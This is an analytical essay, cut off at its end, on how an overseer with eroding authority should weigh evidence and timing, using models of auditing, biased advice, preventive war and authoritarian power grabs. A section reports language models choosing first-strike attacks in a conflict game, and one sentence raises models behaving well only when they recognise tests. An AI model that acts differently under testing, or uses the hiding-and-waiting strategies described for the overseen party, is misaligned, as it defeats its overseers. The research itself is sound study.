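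For a random half of the 473 plants, the experimenters assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had the agency recheck a sample of the readings. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of assignment, pay and rechecking, and it did not follow an overseer in decline. But it does measure how unreliable evidence can become when the overseen party chooses and pays the people who collect it.

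### When the overseen party designs the tests

Even truthful test results can be of little use if the overseen party decides what to test and when. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a firm that wants to keep a product on the market and a regulator that can recall it. The firm cannot falsify or hide a result, but it chooses how thorough each test is and cannot commit to running better tests later. If the two sides disagree only slightly about when a recall is right, the firm reveals everything, but late. If they disagree a lot, the firm starts by releasing just enough information to prevent a recall whenever one is near, and the regulator is no better off than if it had received none.

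In the worked example, real information can be worth nothing to the overseer. Suppose an overseer with a belief of 0.60 must make a final decision today. Without more evidence, it would intervene, at an average loss of 40. Now suppose the firm first offers a test that never accuses an innocent party and exposes five out of nine real threats. The test has a one-in-three chance of proving the threat, in which case the overseer intervenes. Otherwise the overseer's belief falls to exactly 0.40, where standing down is as good as intervening, and it stands down. Its average loss is still 40, but the firm now escapes intervention two times out of three, even though the test is genuine and honestly reported.

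An overseer should therefore ask what a test could have found before taking comfort from the result. Orlov and colleagues also suggest that a firm can gain by having an outside contractor run its trials, because this makes its promise of a thorough test believable. They predict that such trials will be more informative on average than in-house ones, but will come much later. A regulator whose powers may lapse before the trial ends has less reason to wait for the better evidence than one whose powers are permanent.

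### Advice from someone who wants delay

Much of what an overseer hears is advice it cannot verify. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) models a decision-maker who must choose when to take an irreversible step, advised by someone who knows more but would prefer a different date. One example is a head office that relies on a plant manager's advice about when to close the plant. The step is worth θX − I to the decision-maker and θX − I + b to the adviser. Both know the cost I and can see X, which moves at random, but only the adviser knows θ. The adviser favours acting early if b is positive and late if b is negative. The adviser faces no direct penalty for giving misleading advice, and the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to following the advice.

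A simpler example in the paper's appendix shows why the direction of the bias matters. Suppose the best date is equally likely to fall at any time between month 12 and month 24, and the adviser wants to act a month and a half after it. He keeps quiet until his own preferred date and then recommends action. The decision-maker realises that the best date has passed, but she can't go back to it and further delay would only make things worse, so she acts at once. Since she acts when he wants her to, the adviser has no reason to mislead her, and she learns the best date a month and a half late. If she has heard nothing by the middle of month 23, she acts without him because there is so little left to learn.

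Suppose the adviser wants to act a month and a half before the best date. If he recommends action on his preferred date, the decision-maker infers that the best date is still a month and a half away and waits for it. This gives him a motive to speak even sooner, and her a motive to discount what he says. He can credibly tell her only roughly when the best date is, such as whether it falls in the earlier or later part of the range.

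The two cases differ because a decision-maker can postpone a step but can't backdate it. When the adviser favours delay, her inability to go back works like a promise to follow his advice. In the example, her typical timing error (the root-mean-square error) is about 1.4 months with the late-leaning adviser, 2.3 months with the early-leaning one and 3.5 months with no adviser. Grenadier and colleagues' 2015 draft also reports that, in the main model, the decision-maker does better with an adviser who favours delay than with one equally biased towards acting early.

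This is encouraging for overseers mainly when the insider advising them is only mildly reluctant, such as a finance director who will report a problem but would like to give the boss another quarter first. The adviser in the model wants delay, as overseen parties usually do, but also wants the step to happen eventually. Few chief executives will ever recommend their own dismissal. If the bias towards delay is large enough, the advice carries no information and the decision-maker has to rely on her own judgment.

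The decision-maker must also still be able to act when the advice arrives. Grenadier and colleagues, like McDonald and Siegel, account for the chance that the opportunity disappears by adding its hazard rate to the discount rate. But in their model the adviser also loses if the opportunity disappears, whereas an overseen party would usually welcome that. Even when the model works as intended, the adviser gains a good deal of real authority. In one version, the decision-maker keeps all her formal authority but always acts on the adviser's preferred date.

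The decision-maker may learn the truth from an independent source of information in time to act on the best date. Such a source also leaves the adviser with less to gain by holding out, and Grenadier and colleagues show that he therefore speaks up sooner.

### Authority may be least secure when the threat is real

A chief executive who is hiding a fraud has more reason to replace hostile directors than one who is not. In such cases, an overseer is more likely to lose its authority if the threat is real, so a threshold for acting based on its average chance of keeping that authority will be wrong.

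Suppose the coming signal is perfect and the overseer starts with a belief of 0.50 that the threat is real. The overseer's authority has a 0.5 chance of surviving the wait if the threat is real and is certain to survive if it is not, for an average of 0.75. Waiting against a real threat has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. Waiting against an unreal one loses nothing, because a perfect signal never raises a false alarm. The overseer should therefore act now only if its belief is above 40/70, or 0.57. If it used the average chance of survival in both cases, it would calculate the loss against a real threat as 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55 and set the bar too high, at 40/55, or 0.73. At 0.50 it should wait under either calculation, but waiting reduces its expected loss by only 5, not the 12.5 it would calculate using the average.

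The overseer should therefore estimate the hazard of losing its authority assuming the threat is real, because being sure to keep that authority doesn't help if there is no threat to use it against.

Ekström and Wang (2022), in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, solve a version in which evidence arrives continuously. Their example is the hiring problem that Campbell and colleagues later extended. For an overseer, the formula means acting once the odds that the threat is real reach

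(c / d) × γ / (γ − 1)

where c is the loss from intervening against an unreal threat, d is the net gain from intervening against a real one, and γ is the solution greater than 1 of

(ω²/2) × γ(γ − 1) + (λ₀ − λ₁)γ − (r + λ₀) = 0

Here λ₁ is the yearly hazard of losing authority if the threat is real, λ₀ is the hazard if it is not, r is the discount rate and ω measures how clear the evidence is. The table uses the losses from the worked example (c = 40 and d = 60), a discount rate of 4% and an ω of 1. At that ω, a year of evidence separates the two possibilities by one standard deviation on average.

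| Yearly hazard if the threat is real | Yearly hazard if the threat is not real | Bar for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The evidence needed to justify intervening falls steeply as the overseer becomes more likely to lose authority when the threat is real. If the overseer can lose authority only when the threat is not real, the evidence needed rises slightly, because waiting then prevents some needless interventions and no necessary ones.

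### What an overseer can learn from still being in control

If a real threat makes the loss of authority more likely, keeping authority is evidence that the threat is not real. In the example with the perfect signal, an overseer that started at 0.50 and finds its authority intact should lower its belief, before it even sees the signal, to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

This is below the break-even belief of 0.40. Ekström and Wang give the general formula, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance that authority would have lasted this long if it were true. Belief can also fall below the break-even point gradually. If the chance of losing authority is 10% a month when the threat is real and zero when it is not, a belief of 0.50 drops just below 0.40 after four months with authority intact.

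This fits with the lower bar of 0.57 before the wait, when the overseer must allow for a one-in-four chance of losing its authority. If that happens, it will be certain that the threat was real, since nothing else in the example could have removed its authority, but it will no longer be able to act.

A quiet period is evidence of innocence only if a real threat would probably have moved against the overseer by now. The evidence is strongest when the overseen party cannot wait, perhaps because an audit is about to expose it, and when the overseer would notice an attempt to remove its powers. If a patient hostile party would be just as likely as an innocent one to leave the overseer alone for a year, a quiet year should leave a 0.50 belief that the party is hostile unchanged. Similarly, AI developers have reason to doubt a model's good behaviour in tests if it can recognise them.

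Quiet can even be a bad sign, because a guilty chief executive may take care not to provoke the board, while an innocent one may quarrel with it openly. Suppose the board thinks there is a 0.50 chance that the executive is guilty. If it has a 0.9 chance of keeping its authority under a guilty executive and a 0.6 chance under an innocent one, then keeping its authority should raise its estimate of guilt to 0.60.

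In international politics, the patient adversary is a rising state that hides hostile aims while it is weak. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the conventional view that a rising state's cooperation proves little, because a hostile state would cooperate too. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) argues that a declining state can improve this evidence through limited containment short of war. In the model, containment weakens the rising state's incentive to feign cooperation, which makes its cooperation better evidence of its intentions. Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* also uses a model of shifting power, and argues that limited conflict can make assurances believable and forestall a larger conflict. Both papers argue from incentives and do not measure how well declining states have read their rivals.

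### Misjudging one's own decline

An overseer may also be wrong about how fast it is losing authority. It can see its formal powers, but it may not find out how much real authority it has left until it tries to use it. Small errors in the monthly hazard also compound. If an 80% signal is six months away, an overseer that mistakes a 2% monthly hazard for 10% will set its bar at 0.51 instead of 0.65.

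The outbreak of the First World War suggests that whole governments can make this kind of mistake. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the great powers of continental Europe saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. Two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other, so unless these governments had other reasons to prefer an early war, some of them must have misjudged which way the balance was moving.

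Snyder treats the episode as a problem for theories in which states go to war after calculating their interests rationally. According to a summary by SIWPS, Snyder's research institute at Columbia University, anxieties about alliances and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. Mistaken military ideas added to the pressure. An article on the political science site Good Authority points out that all the continental powers planned to open with an attack, mainly because they thought it was the best defense, though each would have done better to stay on the defensive. Their preparations to attack increased everyone's fears and made preventive war look like a way out.

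In Snyder and Levy's *Correspondence* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy disputed the claim that 1914 was everyone's favourite year for war. But if Snyder is right about the causes, an overseer should be wary of a general sense that time is running out, because worries about allies or its own position at home can produce that feeling even when it has lost no power over the other side. The overseer would do better to list the particular events that could end its authority, such as a vote, a court ruling or a key resignation, and estimate the chance of each.

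## What changes when the other side can see the overseer weakening?

An overseen party can often see its overseer weakening as clearly as the overseer can. A chief executive knows when the hostile directors' terms end, and a company knows when the law that restrains it will expire. The overseen party then has good reason to avoid a fight until the overseer is no longer a threat, and it may offer generous concessions in the meantime. But these offers run into the commitment problem, because the overseer can't count on the concessions once it is too weak to enforce them.

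The calculations so far depended on whether the threat was real, but a fight can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, starts from a puzzle about wars, coups and strikes. Fighting uses up resources, so there is usually some division of the whole that would leave both sides better off than fighting over what remains. The standard explanation for why they fail to agree on one is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as how long it is prepared to hold out. Powell builds on 1995 work by the political scientist James Fearon and argues that two sides with no secrets can still fight if the balance of power between them is shifting fast.

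### When no promise is enough

Suppose the overseer and the overseen party divide a surplus of 1 in each period, such as the income from a business. Each values next period's surplus at 0.9 of this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Either side can force a fight at any time. The winner takes the whole stream from then on, but fighting destroys 20% of it, which leaves a prize of 8. If the overseer would win today with probability 0.8, fighting now is worth 6.4 to the overseer and 1.6 to the other party. A peaceful deal would preserve the 2 that fighting destroys, and they could share it.

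Let q be the overseer's chance of winning from the next period onwards. The overseen party could then get 8(1 − q) by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The best peaceful outcome for the overseer is to take all of this period's surplus and, later, everything above that minimum. This is worth

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8(1 − q)) = 2.8 + 7.2q

If q is 0.5, peace on these terms is worth 6.4 to the overseer, the same as fighting today. If q is lower, no peaceful deal is worth as much as fighting.

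| Overseer's chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Value of peace on the best terms | Value of peace on the worst terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 8.20 | 6.40 |
| 0.70 | 6.4 | 7.84 | 6.04 |
| 0.60 | 6.4 | 7.12 | 5.32 |
| 0.50 | 6.4 | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| 0.40 | 6.4 | 5.68 | 3.88 |

If the overseer's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, a deal is possible. For example, a steady 70–30 split is worth 7 to the overseer and 3 to the overseen party, and neither could do better by fighting, now or later. But the overseen party may be able to demand harsher terms once it is stronger. The last column assumes that the overseer gets all of this period's surplus and later only what it could win by fighting. An overseer that expects those terms should fight today unless its chance will stay at 0.75 or above. If its chance will fall to between 0.5 and 0.75, peace depends on whether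 it can count on better terms than these later.

Powell proves a general version of this result. Some costly use of power is unavoidable if every efficient course of play reaches a point at which

δE[Mᵢ′] − Mᵢ > B − (Mᵢ + Mⱼ)

where

- B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in future;
- Mᵢ and Mⱼ are what the rising side i and the declining side j can each guarantee themselves now;
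- E[Mᵢ′] is what the rising side expects to be able to guarantee itself next period;
- δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example.

The left-hand side is the rising side's expected gain in strength over one period, and the right-hand side is what peace would save. In the example, peace saves 2. If the overseer's chance drops to 0.4, the rising side's gain is 0.9 × 4.8 − 1.6, or 2.72, and there will be a fight. If it drops only to 0.7, the gain is 0.56, which is too small to meet the condition. If power isn't shifting, the left-hand side can't be positive, so the condition never holds.

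The result also depends on a limit on how much the rising side can pay in advance. When the overseer's chance is about to fall to 0.4, the best peaceful terms are worth 0.72 less to the overseer than fighting. A party with savings could hand over 0.72 today, on top of all of this period's surplus, and still end up with 3.6, compared with 1.6 from a fight. An overseer dealing with a rich party should therefore ask for money or assets up front, because promises of good behaviour later are worth much less.

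Powell's condition predicts when an overseer that looks after its own share will fight, not whether it should. The fight destroys 2 no matter who wins, and an overseer that acts for the public should count its own loss of position as a harm only to the extent that the public loses too.

### Short leases on power

Powell finds the same mechanism in several other models. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite can stage a coup only in bad economic times. The poor majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but one year of low taxes isn't enough, and the majority has no reason to keep taxes low once the economy recovers. In Fearon's model of separatist wars, rebels fight while the government is briefly weak, because they expect a recovered government to take back whatever it concedes.

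Rui de Figueiredo's model of party politics better fits an overseer near the end of its term. Suppose a party gets 1 in years when only its own policy is in force, 0.6 when both parties' policies are, and nothing when only its rival's is. If the two parties hold office equally often and always repeal each other's policies, each averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 they would get by leaving those policies alone. But a party that is in office 80% of the time averages 0.8 by repealing everything, so it does better to repeal. Its weak rival knows this and has reason, during a rare turn in office, to make its own policy hard to repeal, even if the policy then works less well. De Figueiredo found that American fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were unlikely to stay in control of the state legislature.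 Powell considers this the field with the strongest direct evidence for the mechanism. A regulator that expects to lose its powers may be similarly tempted to write rigid rules while it still can.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) also applies the argument to pre-emptive attacks. If striking first is an advantage, a side that negotiates gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The article adds another cause of war, the cost of keeping an opponent in check. If the two sides in the example each had to spend 0.15 in every period on lawyers or guards, a permanent stand-off would use up 3 in total, while a fight would destroy only 2. One of them might then prefer to fight right away, even if neither was gaining on the other.

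### Slow decline and delayed fights

Powell points out that a party weakens overnight when it loses its legislative majority, but his earlier work suggested that differences in countries' economic growth rates shift military power too slowly to meet the condition and explain wars in this way. On that view, an overseer that loses ground gradually can always find a deal it prefers to fighting.

Krainin (2015) disputes this and shows that a slow shift can also cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough. In the example above, suppose the overseer's chance of winning falls by 0.11 in each period, from 0.80 today to 0.14 after six periods, and then stays there. Powell's condition, which looks only one period ahead, is never met, because no single step comes near the drop of 0.30 that would rule out a deal. But the overseen party could take nothing for six periods and then fight with a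 0.86 chance of victory. That option is worth 6.88 at that point and 3.66 today, so a peaceful deal has to give the party at least 3.66. This leaves the overseer with at most 6.34, slightly less than the 6.4 it can get by fighting now.

An overseer should therefore consider how far its position will eventually fall, as well as how far it will fall by next year. The eventual fall matters less the further off it is, because both sides discount the future. With these numbers, even a complete loss of position can't rule out a deal if the damage takes eight or more periods to occur.

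Krainin also finds that a shift in power may lead to war only after a delay. If the overseer's chance of winning will stay at 0.8 for several periods and then collapse, the overseer can give the other party 0.16 in each quiet period, just enough to keep it from fighting, and take 0.84 itself. Keeping the peace for one more period and then fighting is worth 0.84 + 0.9 × 6.4, or 6.60, more than the 6.4 from fighting at once. The overseer should keep the peace while its position holds and attack just before the collapse, so years of good relations would not show that the coming shift was harmless.

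### Can the rising side hold itself back?

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects to this whole line of argument because most of the models treat the shift in power as outside both sides' control. The rising side can often slow its own growth, and it has good reason to do so if that growth is about to provoke a war that would hurt it.

In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain over a territory in two successive periods, and they also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. A large enough shift in power would lead to war if they could bargain only over the territory. Because they can also bargain over the resources, the rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable, and war never happens in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift would have been.

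In the example, if the overseer's chance is heading for 0.4, it will fight today and the overseen party will get 1.6. If the party instead limits its own growth so that the overseer's chance never falls below 0.75, the overseer can accept peace even on the worst terms. The party gives up this period's surplus and gets a stream worth 4 from the next period on, which is worth 3.6 today. Staying weaker more than doubles its return. The overseer has to trust that the limit will hold, but it doesn't have to trust the party to be generous.

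Chadefaux describes several cases in which states limited their own strength. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed to limits that meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority. The authority had no troops to enforce its rulings, but its monitoring would give early warning if either country started to rearm.

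The cases show that such bargains are possible, but not how often they prevent a war. Nobody knows whether Britain and the United States would have fought without the treaty. Japan also signed it, and was at war with both less than twenty years later. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres from the German border, and Germany declared war on France four days later. Chadefaux argues that the visible cases are a small part of the total, because many states hold back without negotiation when they expect their growth to alarm others. That is plausible, but without a record it is hard to tell whether a state held back or had no ambition to grow.

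Chadefaux also describes conditions under which the bargain fails. A state can't give away experience or morale the way it can scrap a ship. Some strengths, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided, so the rising side can offer only too much or too little. The most serious difficulty arises when the source of power is also what the rising side wants. A growing economy makes a country both richer and stronger, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. In that version of the model, war can break out if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. The declining side needs a large concession now to make up for its weakness later, and an impatient opponent won't make one.

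Many overseen parties are in this last position. A young company usually wants growth most, and growth also puts it beyond its overseer's reach. It may readily accept an outside monitor or a ban on lobbying but refuse any limit on its size.

### Noticing a power grab and stopping it

The models so far assume that both sides can see how power is shifting. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, studies overseers who can't see it clearly. They are the allies who govern with a dictator, and their only real sanction against him is a coup. He can use his position to take more power at their expense, and they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing when they decide whether to rebel. If they let a real power grab pass, he becomes stronger and a later coup is less likely to succeed. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the allies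 can still threaten him, and an established dictatorship once he has gotten away with enough power grabs that they no longer can.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the threat of a coup can stop working. Suppose a dictator values a power grab at 10 and would lose 50 if he lost office. His allies get an alarm with probability 0.6 if he has made a grab and 0.1 if he hasn't, and they rebel whenever they get one. A grab therefore raises the chance of a rebellion by 0.5. If a rebellion succeeds with probability c, the grab adds 0.5 × c × 50, or 25c, to his expected losses, so he gains from it whenever c is below 0.4. The threat deters him when c is 0.45, but a single piece of bad luck that lowers c to 0.35 removes the deterrent, and each unpunished grab then makes the next one safer for him. The risk of losing authority, which earlier calculations took as given, now comes from the overseen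 party's choice to attack the overseer's authority when it sees that the overseer has become too weak to respond.

With these numbers, the threat also leads to needless rebellions, even when it deters the dictator from grabbing power. An innocent dictator sets off a false alarm 10% of the time, and the allies have to rebel when he does. If they let it be known that they would overlook doubtful alarms, he could safely start grabbing power.

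Svolik argues that the theory explains why dictators vary so widely in how long they last and how much power they concentrate. Leaders in contested dictatorships remain exposed to coups, while those who reach the established stage can expect to die in office. Data on coups show that the risk falls the longer a leader has held power, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern would appear if some leaders were abler or had more favorable circumstances from the start, because coups would remove the weaker leaders early and leave those who had always been hard to remove. The falling risk is therefore not enough to show that dictators become more secure by taking power from their allies.

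Regular meetings of a politburo or council with fixed rules can give the allies better information about what the ruler is doing. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that this is one reason most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. The ruler can't stop calling meetings or ignore the rules without the allies noticing, so they are less likely to rebel over a mistaken suspicion. But better information helps them only if they could still win a rebellion.

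Boix and Svolik's model shows how that ability can disappear. An ally who stays loyal receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. One who joins a challenger receives the challenger's offer, less a punishment r if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share k of the allies join it. Each ally hears about the offer privately and can't be sure what the others have heard. If their estimates differ only slightly, these payoffs imply that an ally should rebel when the offer is above

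k × (b + r)

Suppose b and r are both 1 if the ruler shares as he promised, and only b drops to 0 if he cheats. If half the allies are enough to topple him, a challenger must offer more than 1 to bring down an honest ruler but only more than 0.5 to bring down a cheat. An offer of 0.7 therefore threatens the ruler only if he cheats, which gives the allies what they need to keep him honest. If the ruler grows strong enough that toppling him takes 80% of the allies, he can cheat and still be safe from any offer below 0.8. The offer of 0.7 is then no longer a threat, even though every ally may still be willing to rebel if the rest do.

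Boix and Svolik tested the argument on data about legislatures and leaders' time in office. They had no direct measure of the balance of power inside a regime, so they used a country's dependence on a few exports and the end of the Cold War as proxies. Whether a country had a legislature varied with both proxies in the way the model predicted. Leaders who governed through legislatures also lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns, but this could also be because leaders who already feel secure have less to fear from setting one up.

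Poor information can't fully explain why allies fail to act, since other insiders usually know when a dictator purges a rival. They may stand by because they are split into factions. But even a coalition united against a power grab can fail to resist it if it has enough powerful members that each can hope someone else will take the risk.

A standard model of volunteering shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose each member of a board gains 100 if a power grab is stopped, any one member can stop it by speaking up, and each member who speaks up loses 20. A sole overseer would always speak up. In the equilibrium where all members behave alike, each speaks up with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between speaking and staying quiet. The chance that nobody speaks is then 4% with two members, 13% with five and 17% with ten. If several members must act together, as a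 coup or a board vote usually requires, each must also decide without knowing who else will join. Adding independent directors may make a board better informed but less likely to act on what it knows.

### Acting before the facts are in

An overseer that fears the other side will move first has less time to learn whether it needs to act. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied when a lone decision-maker should stop gathering evidence and decide. It should stop once its belief reaches a fixed threshold. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) adds a rival to Wald's problem.

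Two players each consider a risky step that will succeed only if some unknown fact is true. Both can buy evidence about it, and the first to take the step does better than the second. Neither can see what the other has learned or done. In the main case, conclusive bad news would arrive faster than conclusive good news, so each player grows more confident as long as no news arrives. If bad news would arrive at a rate of 2 a year and good news at a rate of 1, a player who starts out 50% confident that the fact is true will be 73% confident after a year without news.

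Players who start out rather doubtful gather evidence for a while and then stop at a random moment. By then they are more confident that the risky step is worth taking, but the rival is also more likely to have taken it already, so further research brings less benefit. If they start out more optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they gather no evidence and each immediately chooses at random whether to take the step or give it up. Bai finds that this equilibrium exists even when evidence is free. Even then, a player who stops to do research risks the rival taking the step first.

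The model fits rivals who are considering the same step, such as two states that could each seize the same island. A board and a chief executive are considering different steps, and the executive already knows whether the board's suspicions are true. But the trade-off between acting first and being right still applies, and the board also risks alerting the executive by making inquiries.

In the example from the earlier sections, an overseer with a belief of 0.60 should wait for an 80% signal if its authority has at least a 78% chance of surviving until then. A board with that belief and a 90% chance of keeping its authority while the executive suspects nothing should therefore wait. But suppose the board has to open an inquiry to get the signal, and the executive hears about it and starts looking for ways to replace the directors. If this lowers the board's chance of keeping its authority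 to 60%, the bar for acting falls to 0.53, and the board should act at once, without the evidence the inquiry was meant to produce. An innocent executive who fears unfair dismissal might react the same way, so the reaction is weak evidence of guilt.

Bai notes that players who can't see whether their rival has already acted have a stronger motive to act first, and so gather less evidence. If each side could verify that the other hadn't acted, both would have more time to learn.

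### Language models in a conflict game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, published in May, Chupilkin (2026) studied some of these pressures in a controlled setting by having AI language models play a simple game of conflict. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst without assigning them numbers: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

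The games used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In the basic version, two copies of a model played for an unknown number of periods. The other three versions each changed one thing: they added a third player, told the players that the game would last exactly ten periods, or let the players send each other public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

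| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, known length of ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The known end date had the strongest effect. A lone decision-maker whose authority is secure until a fixed date can gather evidence and decide near the end. But these players also knew the date, and three-quarters of their wars began in the first period and only one in the tenth. In their written reasoning, players often gave the textbook argument that both sides will attack in the last period, so there is nothing to lose by attacking in the one before, and so on back to the start. This suggests that a public expiry date may bring a confrontation forward when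 both sides stand to gain by striking first.

Part of the third player's effect comes from having one more possible attacker, but individual players were also more likely to attack. By Chupilkin's counts, 149 of the 240 players (62%) attacked in the three-player games, compared with 79 of 160 (49%) in the basic version.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. According to the design description, players could read each other's messages only after the first period. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, yet first-period wars were much rarer when messages were allowed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from players knowing they would be able to talk, or from some other effect of mentioning it in the instructions. Some GPT-5 players used the channel to propose a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round ahead.

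The models also differed greatly. GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 33%. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version but always ended up at war when it knew the length of the game. The rule changes pushed all four models in the same direction, except that Sonnet's rate was already zero before messages were added. The overall percentages depend on which models took part, and 65% is not an estimate of how often states or boards would fight. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to states, and treats the written reasoning as text produced under instructions, which may not reveal how the models decided. The models have also read a great deal of game theory, so recognising a famous problem may partly explain their unanimous result when the end date was known.

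No player in the experiment grew weaker from one period to the next, and there was no hidden fact to investigate. The experiment therefore tests the fear of being attacked first and the effect of a known end, but not Powell's condition. Chupilkin lists shifting capabilities among the features that later experiments could add. One such experiment could lower a player's chance of winning at different speeds to test whether attacks become more common at the speed the condition predicts.

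## Have preventive wars achieved what they were meant to?

States have often attacked a rival because they expected to be in a worse position to fight later. Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed whether a state may attack a rival that has not attacked it and isn't about to, whereas a board has a clear right to dismiss its chief executive. A declining state may therefore have the power to attack but not the formal authority.

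### Is decline a legitimate reason to strike?

The traditional legal test for striking first comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state that fears what its rival may do in three years has time to deliberate, so this standard forbids it to strike. The UN Charter is stricter if read literally, since it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

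The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too narrow. *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) instead requires an evident intention to do harm, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. In Walzer's view, Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 passed this test even if Egypt was not about to attack. A rival's growing strength alone is not enough. However much a state would lose by waiting, it still needs evidence of hostility. Similarly, the erosion of an overseer's authority cannot lower the threshold for acting below the break-even belief.

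In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration proposed to act against terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this pre-emption, though most of what it described was prevention.

A serious argument for this position is that imminence matters because it usually brings strong evidence and a last chance to act. Troops massing on a border provide both. But the last good chance to stop a hidden weapons programme may come years before any attack, and a rule requiring imminence would force a state to let that chance pass, however strong its evidence. Levy observes in *Preventive War* that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they cross an important military threshold, and that the clearest example is getting nuclear weapons.

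The philosopher David Luban replied in another article called *Preventive War* (2004) that a doctrine has to be judged by what happens when every state may use it. Rivals tend to fear each other, and if each may strike over a future danger, each has a new reason to strike first. Luban would allow an exception only for rogue states whose ideology, violent record and arms build-up make an attack likely.

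A general licence would also multiply mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the rivals a state worries about is really planning an attack, and the state's intelligence is right 80% of the time. Among 100 such rivals, the state would get 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. The chance that any given alarm was correct would be only 31%, which is below the break-even belief of 0.40 in the worked example.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), accept that prevention can be justified but object to states judging their own case. They would make a state present its evidence to other states beforehand and submit to an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if it proved wrong. They also want harm to foreigners counted in full. If 30 of the 40 lost by intervening falls on the target's population and the attacker ignores it, the attacker's break-even belief is 0.10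 instead of 0.40. The drawback of their scheme is that presenting the evidence may warn the target, and the review may outlast the opportunity to act.

Defenders of prevention have the better argument in the case of a single state that has excellent evidence and one chance to act. Judging how often states have been in that position requires looking at the historical record.

### Germany in 1914

Russia had been rebuilding its army since its defeat by Japan in 1905. A programme that became law in the summer of 1914 would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. Germany planned to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still mobilising, so faster Russian railways would ruin the plan. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged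 him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win one.

Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war to make their country a world power. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) treats the fear of Russian growth as the main cause. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across all the powers. The documents do not settle the disagreement. Jagow recorded his conversation with Moltke after the war, when German officials had strong reasons to present an aggressive war as a defensive one. The diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the chancellor, records the chancellor's dread of Russia, but scholars have suspected Riezler of rewriting the entries for July 1914.

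If fear of Russia was the main motive, German leaders had good evidence that Russia would be stronger by 1917 but poor evidence that it would then attack. The window was closing in that their existing war plan would soon stop working, but they could have adopted another. They would probably have learned more about Russia's intentions and alliances by waiting. Britain's understanding with Russia was under strain, and Britain and Germany had recently settled several colonial disputes.

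Germany did defeat Russia, which signed a separate peace in March 1918. But the invasion of Belgium had helped bring Britain into the war, the United States joined in 1917, and Germany lost about two million soldiers and its empire. Its leaders' worst error was therefore underestimating how much they could lose by acting. In the worked example, if the overseer would lose more by intervening than the 100 it is meant to save, even certainty about the threat would not justify intervening.

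### Israel's strike on Osirak

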